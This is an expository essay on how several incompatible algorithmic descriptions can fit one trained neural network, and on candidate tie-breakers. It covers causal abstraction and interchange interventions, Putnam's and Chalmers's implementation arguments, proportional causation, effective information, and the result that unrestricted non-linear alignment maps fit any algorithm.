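# Criteria for privileging one computational description of a neural network

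## How several algorithms can fit one network equally well

Engineers train an artificial neural network by feeding examples to a large number of simple arithmetical units and adjusting the strengths of the connections between them until the outputs come out right. Nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover that procedure by producing a computational description, which consists of an algorithm that the network supposedly carries out and a mapping. The mapping is a rule that matches states of the network to states of the algorithm. Several incompatible descriptions of one network can pass every test that researchers now accept, a situation called non-identifiability. A further criterion meant to choose among these descriptions is called a tie-breaker.

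Philosophers and engineers had met a version of the problem long before, in a device with three wires.

### One gate, two readings

An electronic device has two input wires and one output wire. Each wire's voltage is either high or low, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If high stands for true, the device is an AND gate, since the output is true exactly when both inputs are. If high stands for false instead, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same hardware is an OR gate.

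| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is true | If high is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
| low | high | low | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| high | low | low | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
| high | high | high | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace essentially this example to the engineer Ralph Slutz, around 1950. They conclude that neither labelling is privileged, so it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. However, a NOT gate stays a NOT gate when the labels are swapped, and any circuit built only from parts that the swap leaves unchanged also keeps its function.

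Dewhurst's *Individuation Without Representation* (2016) credits the label swap to Mark Sprevak and remarks that the philosopher Oron Shagrir does not seem to consider it. Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) describes a related but different example, a gate with three bands of voltage. The gate emits more than 5 volts if both inputs exceed 5, less than 2.5 volts if both inputs are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. It computes AND if the line between false and true is set at 5 volts, and OR if the line is set at 2.5 volts. The higher voltage means "true" in both cases, but the voltages are grouped differently. This ambiguity about grouping turns out to be the more important one for neural networks.

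### Matching an algorithm to a network

The units of a network are arranged in layers, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights fixed during training, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum to get its activation. An algorithm is a procedure with definite steps, each of which computes the value of a variable from the values of earlier variables.

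A network small enough to check by hand can illustrate the remaining definitions. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The inputs A and B are each 0 or 1. One hidden unit computes A + B. The other computes A + B − 1, but outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's output is the first unit's value minus twice the second's, and it counts as true when it is above one half.

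| A | B | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One candidate algorithm computes "A OR B" and "A AND B", then returns true if the OR is true and the AND is false. The mapping assigns the OR step to the first hidden unit, where 0 means false and both 1 and 2 mean true, and the AND step to the second, where 0 means false and 1 means true. Under this mapping, every row of the table agrees with the algorithm.

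That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The first unit also reaches 2 exactly when both inputs are 1, so we could map the AND step to it instead, with 2 as true and anything lower as false, and the rows would agree just as well. Telling the two mappings apart requires an intervention, which means setting an internal state and observing what changes downstream. An interchange intervention sets the state to the value it takes on another input. For example, the first unit's activation is 2 when A = 1 and B = 1. If we run the network on A = 0, B = 1 but replace the first unit's usual activation of 1 with that 2, the output becomes 2, which counts as true. Making the same swap in the algorithm gives true if we borrow the value of the OR step, which matches the network, but false if we borrow the value of the AND step, which does not.

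Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Pairing each of the four inputs to run on with each of the four to borrow from gives sixteen swaps. Reading the first unit as OR scores sixteen, while reading it as AND scores six. Reading the second unit as AND also scores sixteen. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network when its steps respond to interventions as the matched network states do. Researchers also make these swaps in language models, where the method is called activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that activation patching was later recast as an interchange intervention in the theory of causal abstraction.

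A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is thought to produce a given behaviour. If the XOR network had a third hidden unit with a weight of zero to the output, the circuit would be everything except that unit. Implementation is the relation a network must bear to an algorithm to count as running it. Whether perfect IIA is enough for implementation is a large part of the dispute. The answer depends on how much freedom the mapping has, since by a theorem any algorithm can match any network if the mapping is unrestricted. The mappings here are simple cut-offs on single units, so the results that follow are not due to unrestricted mappings.

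### Counting the fits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many descriptions of a network pass the usual tests when one checks all the candidates instead of stopping at the first success. They trained a network to compute XOR and kept it small enough to search exhaustively, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They ran the search in two directions, first starting from parts of the network and looking for algorithms that fit them, then starting from candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that implement them.

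One search enumerated every possible sub-network of a network, ran each on its own, and kept the 85 that reproduced XOR without error. For each of these circuits, it then tried, layer by layer, to interpret every unit as a logic gate. An interpretation passed if some threshold on the unit's activation separated the cases where the gate should be true from those where it should be false. The circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, giving 45,543 descriptions in all.

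The other search began with algorithms. Of the 56 formulas of limited depth that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation, the researchers tested two on this network. They tried every way of assigning the formulas' intermediate gates to groups of units and scored each mapping by IIA. A mapping was perfect if every gate had an IIA of 1, and minimal if no larger perfect mapping contained it. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each algorithm.

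These two totals should not carry the same weight, because the circuit-first search tests readings only on ordinary runs and never intervenes. An appendix lists all 24 readings of one circuit in a similar network. Four of them agree on every hidden unit and differ only in the gate they assign to the output. On real inputs, the two units feeding that output always have opposite values, and all four gates give the same result. The gates differ only when both inputs are true or both are false, which an intervention could bring about. So some of the 45,543 are ties only because the test is lenient.

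The same list also contains a conflict that is harder to resolve. In half of the readings, one first-layer unit is a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are true), with the cut-off just below zero, while in the other half it is a NOR gate (true only when neither input is), with the cut-off at 0.321. As with Shagrir's movable line, the gate depends on where the cut-off is placed, here in a trained network.

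The algorithm-first search yields fewer results, but they are harder to dismiss because the 159 mappings have already passed every interchange intervention. In a larger batch of networks trained on single gates, Méloux and colleagues found an average of 2.7 perfectly aligned algorithms per network, each with about 2.8 minimal mappings, compared with about 107,000 readings per network from the circuit-first search. The strict causal test therefore leaves far fewer candidates, but still more than one on average.

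Larger networks typically had more descriptions. With hidden layers of two units, the median network had 38 descriptions by the circuit-first route and 8 by the algorithm-first route. With layers of five units, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits to remain feasible.

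When the researchers trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute several gates at once, the number of algorithms that fit each network fell with each added gate, up to four. Beyond four, there was no statistically reliable drop. They had expected the number to fall, reasoning that a network computing more gates has less spare structure in which to find alternative algorithms. The result is mildly encouraging for language models, which do many things at once, but it is weak evidence because the drop levelled off at four gates. With longer training, the number fell modestly once the training error was very low. Several algorithms also fit each of the untrained networks that happened to compute a gate.

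The largest network in the study learned to tell zeros from ones in images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 128, 128, 3, 3 and 3 units. Nobody can enumerate all the circuits in a network this large, so the researchers searched only its narrow end, which has the shape 3-3-3-1, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the wide front part has at least one valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can continue it, so the whole network has at least that many. This result concerns only circuits, not rival algorithms.

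These numbers mostly do not come from repeating the AND/OR trick, because Méloux and colleagues excluded relabellings. In reading circuits, they always assigned 1 to the higher activations, so swapping 0 and 1 could not add to the count. In the larger experiments, they also left out algorithms that differ only by negated gates. The exclusion seems incomplete in one place. For one example network, the appendix lists "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none" as separate algorithms located in the same two units, although flipping the labels on those units turns one into the other. The algorithm counts may therefore be slightly high. But relabelling cannot turn a NAND into a NOR at the same unit if the higher activation means true in both, and it cannot move a gate from one unit to another.

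### Which differences need a tie-breaker

Some descriptions of a network differ only in their labels. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* (Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024) quotes the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini's view that relabelling "does not alter how the system works", and that the real problem is how to group the physical states. *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* (Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, 2022) also treats grouping and interpretation as separate matters. Not everyone accepts that relabelling is harmless. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns AND into OR, which is a different function, and some philosophers decide between the two by what the voltages represent. Still, no experiment on the network could decide between descriptions that differ only in their labels, or needs to, because they agree about every state of the network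 and everything each state causes.

Other pairs differ in grain, meaning how much of the network's detail they keep. For example, the first unit of the hand-made XOR network can be described as counting the true inputs, with values 0, 1 and 2, or as computing OR. Merging the values 1 and 2 turns the count into OR. The two descriptions are compatible, much as a distance can be given to the nearest metre or the nearest kilometre.

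Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify in the same way but posit different computational descriptions. The explanations may propose different algorithms for one behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second case is often less serious than the first, because a network may have several routes to the same result. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models of the Pythia family for the task of copying a token that had appeared earlier in a sequence. The circuits looked different depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. Yet connections found with one sort of token worked for the others, and interchange interventions showed that the internal states were exchangeable, so two circuit diagrams with little in common may describe the same computation.

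Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports a similar result for individual units. Three small language models answered two-step riddles, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of twelve selected units from a run on the easier question of who the main character is usually changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of twelve. Among the riddles where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This is a pilot study, and it bears more on where in the network the computation happens than on which algorithm the network uses.

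In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of working out which of two named people receives something in a sentence. The searches used thousands of combinations of settings, all from published practice. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late ones. What the circuits did was also almost uncorrelated, so they were not interchangeable. But the settings included different measures of success, so the circuits had not all passed the same test. The study is therefore better evidence that the result depends on the choice of method than that several circuits fit the network equally well.

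One could deny that even moving the cut-off produces rival descriptions. Shagrir's gate has three voltage bands, and both AND and OR can be derived from the full three-band table by merging bands. Perhaps the gate "really" computes the three-valued function, and AND and OR are coarser descriptions of it. Dewhurst takes roughly this view, but admits that, taken to its limit, it could mean that no two physical devices ever perform the same computation. For a neural network, the description that merges nothing is the full list of weights and activations, which is what the description was supposed to explain. Anyone who wants a shorter algorithm has to merge states and justify merging those states rather than others. Méloux and colleagues see no agreed criterion for deciding which to merge, and they doubt that preferring the simplest candidate would settle it.

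### Support, and what the support is for

People often confuse the question of which description has the best support with the question of whether there is a fact about which algorithm the network implements. A criterion for choosing between descriptions can be read metaphysically, as determining which algorithm the network in fact implements, or as a convenience that only picks the description most useful to someone. For example, a researcher who prefers descriptions that still hold on new inputs may believe that such a description captures what the network was doing all along, or may just want predictions that hold up.

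Philosophers disagree about whether any fact settles which function a physical system computes. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, define indeterminacy as the case where a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and no fact settles which. Shagrir (2001) argued that the task a system performs narrows the choice, and that observers don't decide what the task is. The visual system, for example, works out depth whether or not researchers choose to study how. An engineer who wants to predict or repair a network can ignore this dispute. Méloux and colleagues consider that position reasonable because an explanation that predicts well and gives control may not need to be the only one.

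The view that experience depends on which algorithm a system implements faces a problem if two incompatible algorithms fit a network equally well and only one is the kind that produces experience. If the criterion for choosing between them reflects only convenience, then either there is no fact about whether the network has experiences, or the fact changes with the interests of whoever describes it. Both options are hard to believe about pain. One could reply that the network runs every algorithm that fits, so one experience-producing algorithm among hundreds would be enough, or that experience depends only on what all the fitting descriptions share. Both replies are claims about what a network really implements, so they need the metaphysical reading of some criterion to be true.

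## The view that the closest match to cause and effect decides

A criterion for what a network implements has to depend on the network, not on the person describing it. Causal structure is the obvious candidate. On this view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm's parts affect one another as the matching parts of the network do. If two incompatible algorithms seem to fit equally well, nobody has yet tried the intervention that separates them. In the hand-made XOR network, for example, a single swap separated the OR and AND readings of the first hidden unit.

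Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give the view a precise form. They hold that a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, and they are inclined to think that this is also enough. The condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is any allowed intervention on the network. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω does the same for interventions. So if we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, we must get what the algorithm gives when we make the translated intervention there.

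Their example is a network that judges whether two pairs of items show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two answers agree. Two hidden units in the network process the first pair. One subtracts the second input from the first, the other does the reverse, and both replace negative results with zero. The two units therefore have equal values exactly when the inputs match, and the mapping assigns the step "the first pair match" to the two units together. A later layer of hidden units corresponds to no step in the algorithm, but the algorithm still gets the effects of interventions right. The condition is demanding when mappings are this simple, although a mapping without limits can fit any algorithm to any network.

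### Rocks and walls

Interventions matter to this view because a looser condition fails badly. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers sets out the argument in detail in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). For example, we can match a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Gravity and radiation from outside keep the rock from ever being in exactly the same total state twice, so we can divide its history into seven one-minute stages that don't overlap. If we label the first, third, fifth and seventh stages A and the others B, the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. A different grouping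 would match the rock to a different automaton.

Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so on the textbook definition of computation the wall is running WordStar. If that were right, non-identifiability would be total and could be demonstrated without a neural network.

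Chalmers replies that the rock matches only one run of the automaton. An automaton also has rules for states it did not visit, and Putnam's mapping gives those states no counterpart in the rock. Even the transitions that did occur were unreliable, because a slightly different environment could have put the rock in a different state. Chalmers therefore requires transitions to hold counterfactually. If the automaton's rules take A to B, the object must move from any state that maps to A to one that maps to B, however it reached the first state.

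Chalmers himself shows that this is not enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock (any part that reliably goes through a series of states) and a dial (any part that stays where someone sets it). Each dial setting starts its own reliable sequence, and these sequences can cover all the states of any automaton that takes no input. Adding inputs helps, because one state can then lead to several others. But an object with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If such an object always outputs zero, it would count as running a program that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

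Chalmers addresses this problem by giving states components. A state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of values. Each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the transition rules must hold for every combination of values. The record-keeping trick would then require each region to store the previous contents of all the regions. With three components, the system would grow to about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size within 100 steps. Chalmers admits that such a system would satisfy his definition. He thinks it shouldn't count, but leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

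A neural network's units are ready-made components, and interchange interventions produce the unusual combinations of component states that Chalmers's definition covers. In the XOR network, no input sets the first hidden unit to 2 and the second to 0, but swapping in a unit's value from another input does.

Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter at all. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) answers Chalmers with the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system goes through the sequence of states of a given automaton's run. Chalmers also mentions a puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection that happens to be idle makes some counterfactuals false without changing anything that actually happens, and Maudlin thought this could not change or end an experience. The puzzle is serious for computational theories of consciousness.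 It is less of a problem for the claim that counterfactuals show which algorithm a network runs, because counterfactuals distinguish running a program from replaying a recording of it. Researchers can also check a neural network's counterfactuals by experiment.

Searle expected that a stricter, causal definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar, but he thought the underlying problem would remain, because a physical state counts as computational only when someone assigns it a role. Chalmers answers that observers may choose which description to use, but whether the system fits that description is an objective matter, so the wall does not run WordStar whatever anyone says. That seems right, but many descriptions can still fit the same system. Chalmers expects a brain to implement many automata at different levels of detail, and Shagrir argues that accounts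 of this kind even allow one system to implement different complex automata at once. Chalmers's conditions therefore rule out the rock without choosing among the descriptions that a real network satisfies.

### Two pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a clear example supporting the claim that ties come from too few interventions. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is A OR B. The output therefore always equals X, and either unit alone would be enough to produce it.

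The usual test of which circuit produces the behaviour, called faithfulness, is to keep the units in a proposed circuit, set all the others to zero and compare the output with the original. Keeping only A reproduces the original output, since B is then 0 and the output equals A, which equals X. Keeping only B works for the same reason, and keeping both also works. Keeping neither gives an output of 0 every time, which is wrong with probability p. Three of the four possible circuits therefore tie with no errors.

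A preference for small circuits removes {A, B} and leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping the names of A and B turns {A} into {B} without changing the network, so any rule that treats the two units alike must give the two circuits the same score.

Forcing the units to particular values shows which description fits better. The circuit {B} fixes A at zero, so it predicts that forcing A to 1 will change nothing. But in the real network, doing so makes the output 1 even when X is 0.

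| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} gets every column right. The interventions are also interchange interventions, because forcing A to 1 gives it the value it would have on the input X = 1. The same experiment shows that the output gate is OR rather than AND. On ordinary runs A and B are always equal, so "A AND B" would fit as well as "A OR B", but with A at 1 and B at 0, an AND gate would output 0 and an OR gate would output 1.

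This is a success for the causal view, because the tie came entirely from a weak test and the preference for smaller circuits had ruled out the right answer. More generally, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding interventions to a test can only reduce the set of descriptions that pass it perfectly.

It is a very small network, though, and we knew in advance which units to force. In a large network, a backup route may operate only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that would expose it is an open problem. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings, which shows that a high IIA for one explanation doesn't rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one. A defender of the view can reply that interchange interventions only give a unit values that it has on some input, so perhaps we should try the other possible interventions too.

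### The finest description always wins

Algorithmic descriptions do badly when hidden units are set to values that no input produces. If the first hidden unit in the hand-made XOR network is set to 3, which is such a value, and the second to 1, the network's output is the first unit minus twice the second, or 3 − 2 = 1, which counts as true. In the algorithm, OR and AND are both true, so the answer is false. The algorithm passed all sixteen swaps but fails this test, and only the original arithmetic description still matches the network.

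This view has a problem with grain, because it favors the most detailed description. The complete list of a network's weights and activations leaves nothing out, so it matches the network under any intervention. A shorter description can equal it on some questions and will usually do worse on others, but it can never do better. If fidelity to cause and effect is all that counts, the best description of a language model is billions of numbers. Even in the two-pathway example, the winning circuit contained every internal unit. Geiger and colleagues start from a related argument, made by many philosophers and cognitive scientists, that unlimited power to record and manipulate a brain would still leave us far from understanding it.

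One solution is to allow only interventions that use ordinary values. Geiger and colleagues' definition permits this, since a mapping may leave some network states without a counterpart in the algorithm. The OR/AND algorithm then passes again, but its rivals may pass too. A causal test that doesn't exclude every short description will admit several. If two short descriptions both correctly summarize the same causal structure, they predict the same result for any experiment that both cover, so no such experiment can distinguish them.

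Another option is to accept all the descriptions that pass, as Chalmers does with the brain. This is coherent, and harmless where the descriptions differ only in how much detail they keep, but it gives up causal match as a tie-breaker. To keep the tie-breaker, a defender has to show that a coarse description can be better than the complete one on causal grounds, not just easier to handle. *Emergence as the conversion of information* calls the opposing view the "null hypothesis" of reductionism, which holds that the finest level contains all the information and that coarse descriptions are useful only because our computing power is limited. If that hypothesis is true, we attribute algorithms to networks only for convenience.

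### Proportional causes

In *Mental Causation* (1992), the philosopher Stephen Yablo offered a reason to reject the hypothesis. He proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which means specific enough to produce it but no more specific than necessary. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is not specific enough, so the proportional cause is that the triangle was red. Hoel's *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026) gives a similar example. The exact state of every particle in a room would let us predict that the thermostat reads 20°C, but many other arrangements would have led to the same reading, whereas the room's temperature is necessary for it.

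For the first unit of the XOR network, proportionality clearly supports the OR reading, which merges 1 and 2 and keeps 0 separate. Changing the unit from 1 to 2 never affects whether the output is true, regardless of whether the second unit is at 0 or 1. Changing it from 0 to 1 does when the second unit is at 0. The exact count is more specific than it needs to be, and the AND reading merges the wrong values.

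The same procedure might show whether NAND or NOR better describes the trained unit that Méloux and colleagues could read as either. The unit's activation is lowest when both inputs are true, highest when neither is, and in between when exactly one is. We could force the activation to an intermediate value and see how the rest of the network responds. The same response as to a high value would favour NAND, and the same response as to a low value would favour NOR. If the response differs from both, neither gate is right and we should treat the activation as having three values.

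The weakness of this view is that we must first choose how finely to describe the effect. If we care about the XOR network's exact output and not just whether it is true, then values of 1 and 2 in the first unit have different effects, and the count becomes the proportional cause. An image classifier's final label is a fairly natural choice of effect. For a language model, the effect could be the most likely next word or the whole list of probabilities, and choosing the whole list favours more detailed descriptions of every earlier variable.

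### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure causal power directly, in a way that would let a coarse description win outright. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi first made the argument in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013), with a measure called effective information (EI) that Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory, had developed earlier. To calculate EI, we force a system into each of its n states equally often and see what follows. EI is the number of bits that the forced state tells us about the next one:

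EI = (1/n) × the sum over all states s of D(effects of s ‖ average effects),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the effects of one state depart from the average over all of them.

Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, works through a system with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to 1, 2 or 3 with probability 1/3, and state 4 always leads to itself. Averaged over the four starting states, every next state has probability 1/4. Knowing that the system started in state 1 raises the probability of each possible successor from 1/4 to 1/3, which is worth log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. States 2 and 3 are worth the same. Starting in state 4 raises the probability of its successor from 1/4 to 1, which is worth 2 bits. So at the fine level

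EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

If states 1, 2 and 3 are merged into one, the merged state always leads to itself, as state 4 does. Each of these two states raises the probability of its successor from 1/2 to 1, so the coarse description has an EI of exactly 1 bit. Removing all the randomness raises EI by more than having fewer states lowers it. Hoel compares this to a code that sends fewer distinct messages over a noisy line so that each one arrives intact.

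Most neural networks have no noise of this kind. The same input and weights give the same activations every time, and a language model that picks its words at random does so only after computing their probabilities. If every state of a deterministic system leads to a different successor, the fine description already has log₂(n) bits, which *Flickering Emergences* gives as the upper limit for n states. For four states the limit is 2 bits, and merging states can only lower this number.

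But deterministic systems can also send several states to the same successor. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 1, while state 4 still leads to itself. EI at the fine level is (3/4) × log₂(4/3) + (1/4) × log₂(4), or 0.81 bits again, and the coarse description still has 1 bit. In a larger example from Hoel, six deterministic AND gates have an EI of 2.43 bits at the fine level and 3 bits at the coarse level. Such convergence is common in neural networks. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero sends many different inputs to the same value, and a classifier gives thousands of images the same label. So the complete description of a deterministic network can have lower EI than a coarser one.

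Has it really lost, though? The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, objects that Hoel compares the two levels under different conditions. Forcing all four fine states equally often puts the system in the merged state three quarters of the time. Forcing the two coarse states equally often puts it there half of the time. If we use the same proportions at both levels, the advantage disappears, with or without randomness:

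| How often we force each state | Fine level | Coarse level |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four fine states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each coarse state half the time, divided evenly within the merged state | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the 0.81 in the upper row with the 1 in the lower row. Aaronson objects that the full fine state must predict at least as well as a summary of it, since we can work out the summary from the full state but not the reverse. I think this refutes the claim that the coarse level contains extra information about what happens next.

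Hoel defends treating the states of each level equally, arguing that otherwise the causal strength of a light switch would depend on how many atoms were involved. But Hoel agrees that a theory of emergence shouldn't rest on that assumption, and the revised 2026 version uses different scores. One is equivalent to the information in the table divided by log₂ of the number of states. The coarse level now scores higher even under matched conditions, with 1/1 in the lower row compared with 1/2 for the fine level. *Consilience in Causation* reports that coarse descriptions can also score higher on more than a dozen other measures of causation. However, because the revised score divides by size, it rewards a description for having fewer states. Having fewer states may be worth rewarding, but it is a form of simplicity, so rewarding it needs its own defence.

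Other critics question whether the coarse descriptions are faithful enough. *Causal Emergence* (2022) argues that interventions on Hoel's coarse variables are ambiguous. For instance, forcing the system into the merged state does not specify whether to put it in state 1, 2 or 3. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), choosing the grouping with the highest EI ignores how badly that grouping distorts the underlying dynamics, and later work adds a separate accuracy requirement. Hoel's revised theory also discards coarse descriptions that are inconsistent with the fine one.

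EI has a further drawback for anyone looking for algorithms, as the last step of the XOR network shows. The ordinary values of the two hidden units, three for the first and two for the second, make six combinations. Two of these give a true output, so the EI of the step is 0.92 bits. The OR and AND variables make four combinations, one of which gives true, so the EI is 0.81 bits. If we merge all the combinations that lead to the same answer, we get two states and an EI of 1 bit. EI thus ranks the OR/AND algorithm below the raw values, and ranks both below a description in which the hidden layer simply contains the answer. Dividing by log₂ of the number of states changes the scores to 0.36 for the raw values, 0.41 for the algorithm and 1 for the answer alone. This moves the algorithm up to second place, and under Hoel's revised theory, which allows several levels to contribute, we need not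 discard it. But the top-ranked description still leaves out the intermediate steps we wanted to find.

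## Whether causal tests work without limits on the mapping

The causal tests described so far used simple mappings, such as a cut-off on a single unit. Trained networks tend to spread each piece of information over many units, so researchers usually learn the mapping from data instead. They put a layer's activations h through an invertible function φ, the alignment map, which turns them into an equally long list of new coordinates. To swap a step of the algorithm between two runs, they exchange the coordinates that stand for that step, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish:

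h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h in the base run), with the step's coordinates taken from φ(h in the source run)).

The source run supplies a value, and the base run continues with that value in place. The disagreement begins with how much freedom the mapping φ should have.

### A mapping for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test excludes nothing if φ has complete freedom. Let N be a network and A any algorithm for the same task. Under five assumptions, there is an invertible φ for each layer such that

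output of N on x after the swaps I = output of A on x after the matching swaps ω(I)

for every input x and every combination of interchange interventions I. Every algorithm that gives the right answers therefore has a mapping with an IIA of exactly 100%. The assumptions are:

1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them one by one. Sentences and digital images meet this condition.
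2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each output, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give it.
4. The network is deep and wide enough for each step of the algorithm to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

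A small network that computes XOR illustrates the proof. It has two hidden units, and their pair of activations is different for each of the four inputs. The inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are numbered 1 to 4, and φ maps the activations for input k to the pair (k, k), so either coordinate identifies the input. The first coordinate represents a step of the algorithm, and the second is spare.

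Suppose the algorithm stores A and then compares it with B. If we run the network on input 1 but take the stored value from input 3, we get the pair (3, 1). No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations φ⁻¹ assigns to it. The algorithm answers true for this pair, because its stored A is 1 (from input 3) and B is 0 (from input 1). We therefore pick unused activations that make the network output true, and match the algorithm's answers on the other eleven mixed pairs in the same way. A rival algorithm that stores B and compares it with A would answer false after the same swap, since both values are 0, so for that algorithm we pick activations that make the network output false. Choosing activations this way gives both algorithms perfect scores on the same network.

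The full proof repeats this layer by layer. Unused activations never run out, because there are only countably many inputs and swaps, while uncountably many settings lead to each output. φ is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The construction is like Putnam's rock, except that the mapping also gets right the counterfactuals that interchange interventions test.

The hand-made XOR network violates the second assumption, because its hidden units have the values 1 and 0 for both (0,1) and (1,0). When the algorithm that stores A runs on (0,0), borrowing A from (0,1) should give false and borrowing it from (1,0) should give true. The hidden units have the same values in both cases, so no mapping can get both right. Larger networks are less likely to violate this assumption. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the design behind most language models)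 with random weights almost surely lose no information. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. To test whether one could be found, Sutter and colleagues used distributed alignment search. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained φ on examples of swaps until the network's output after each swap matched the algorithm's. They then measured IIA on held-out swaps.

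The experiments compared three kinds of mapping. The identity map leaves activations as they are, so each step of the algorithm must correspond to particular units. A linear map rotates the space of activations, which makes each new coordinate a weighted sum of units. The non-linear map was a small invertible neural network of adjustable size.

One task was the equality task from the previous section, which asks whether two pairs of items show the same relation. Each item was a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and answered more than 99% of cases correctly. Guessing would give an IIA of about 50%. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately matched the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which would suggest that the network has finished the separate comparisons by the third layer. With the non-linear map, the algorithm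 matched every layer almost perfectly, so the results no longer gave evidence about where the network makes the separate comparisons.

The researchers then tried the same algorithm on an untrained network with random weights. The best of five attempts with the most complex mapping reached an IIA above 80%. As they trained the network, simpler mappings gradually scored higher.

However, one algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of mapping. This algorithm copies the first item and does everything else in a single step. The non-linear map could fit it to 1,000 training swaps with over 99% accuracy, but with 1,280,000 swaps, accuracy stayed below about 55% even on the training swaps. The map was probably too small to hold the lookup table that the proof requires. A mapping of fixed size is therefore already limited, and here the limit excluded this algorithm.

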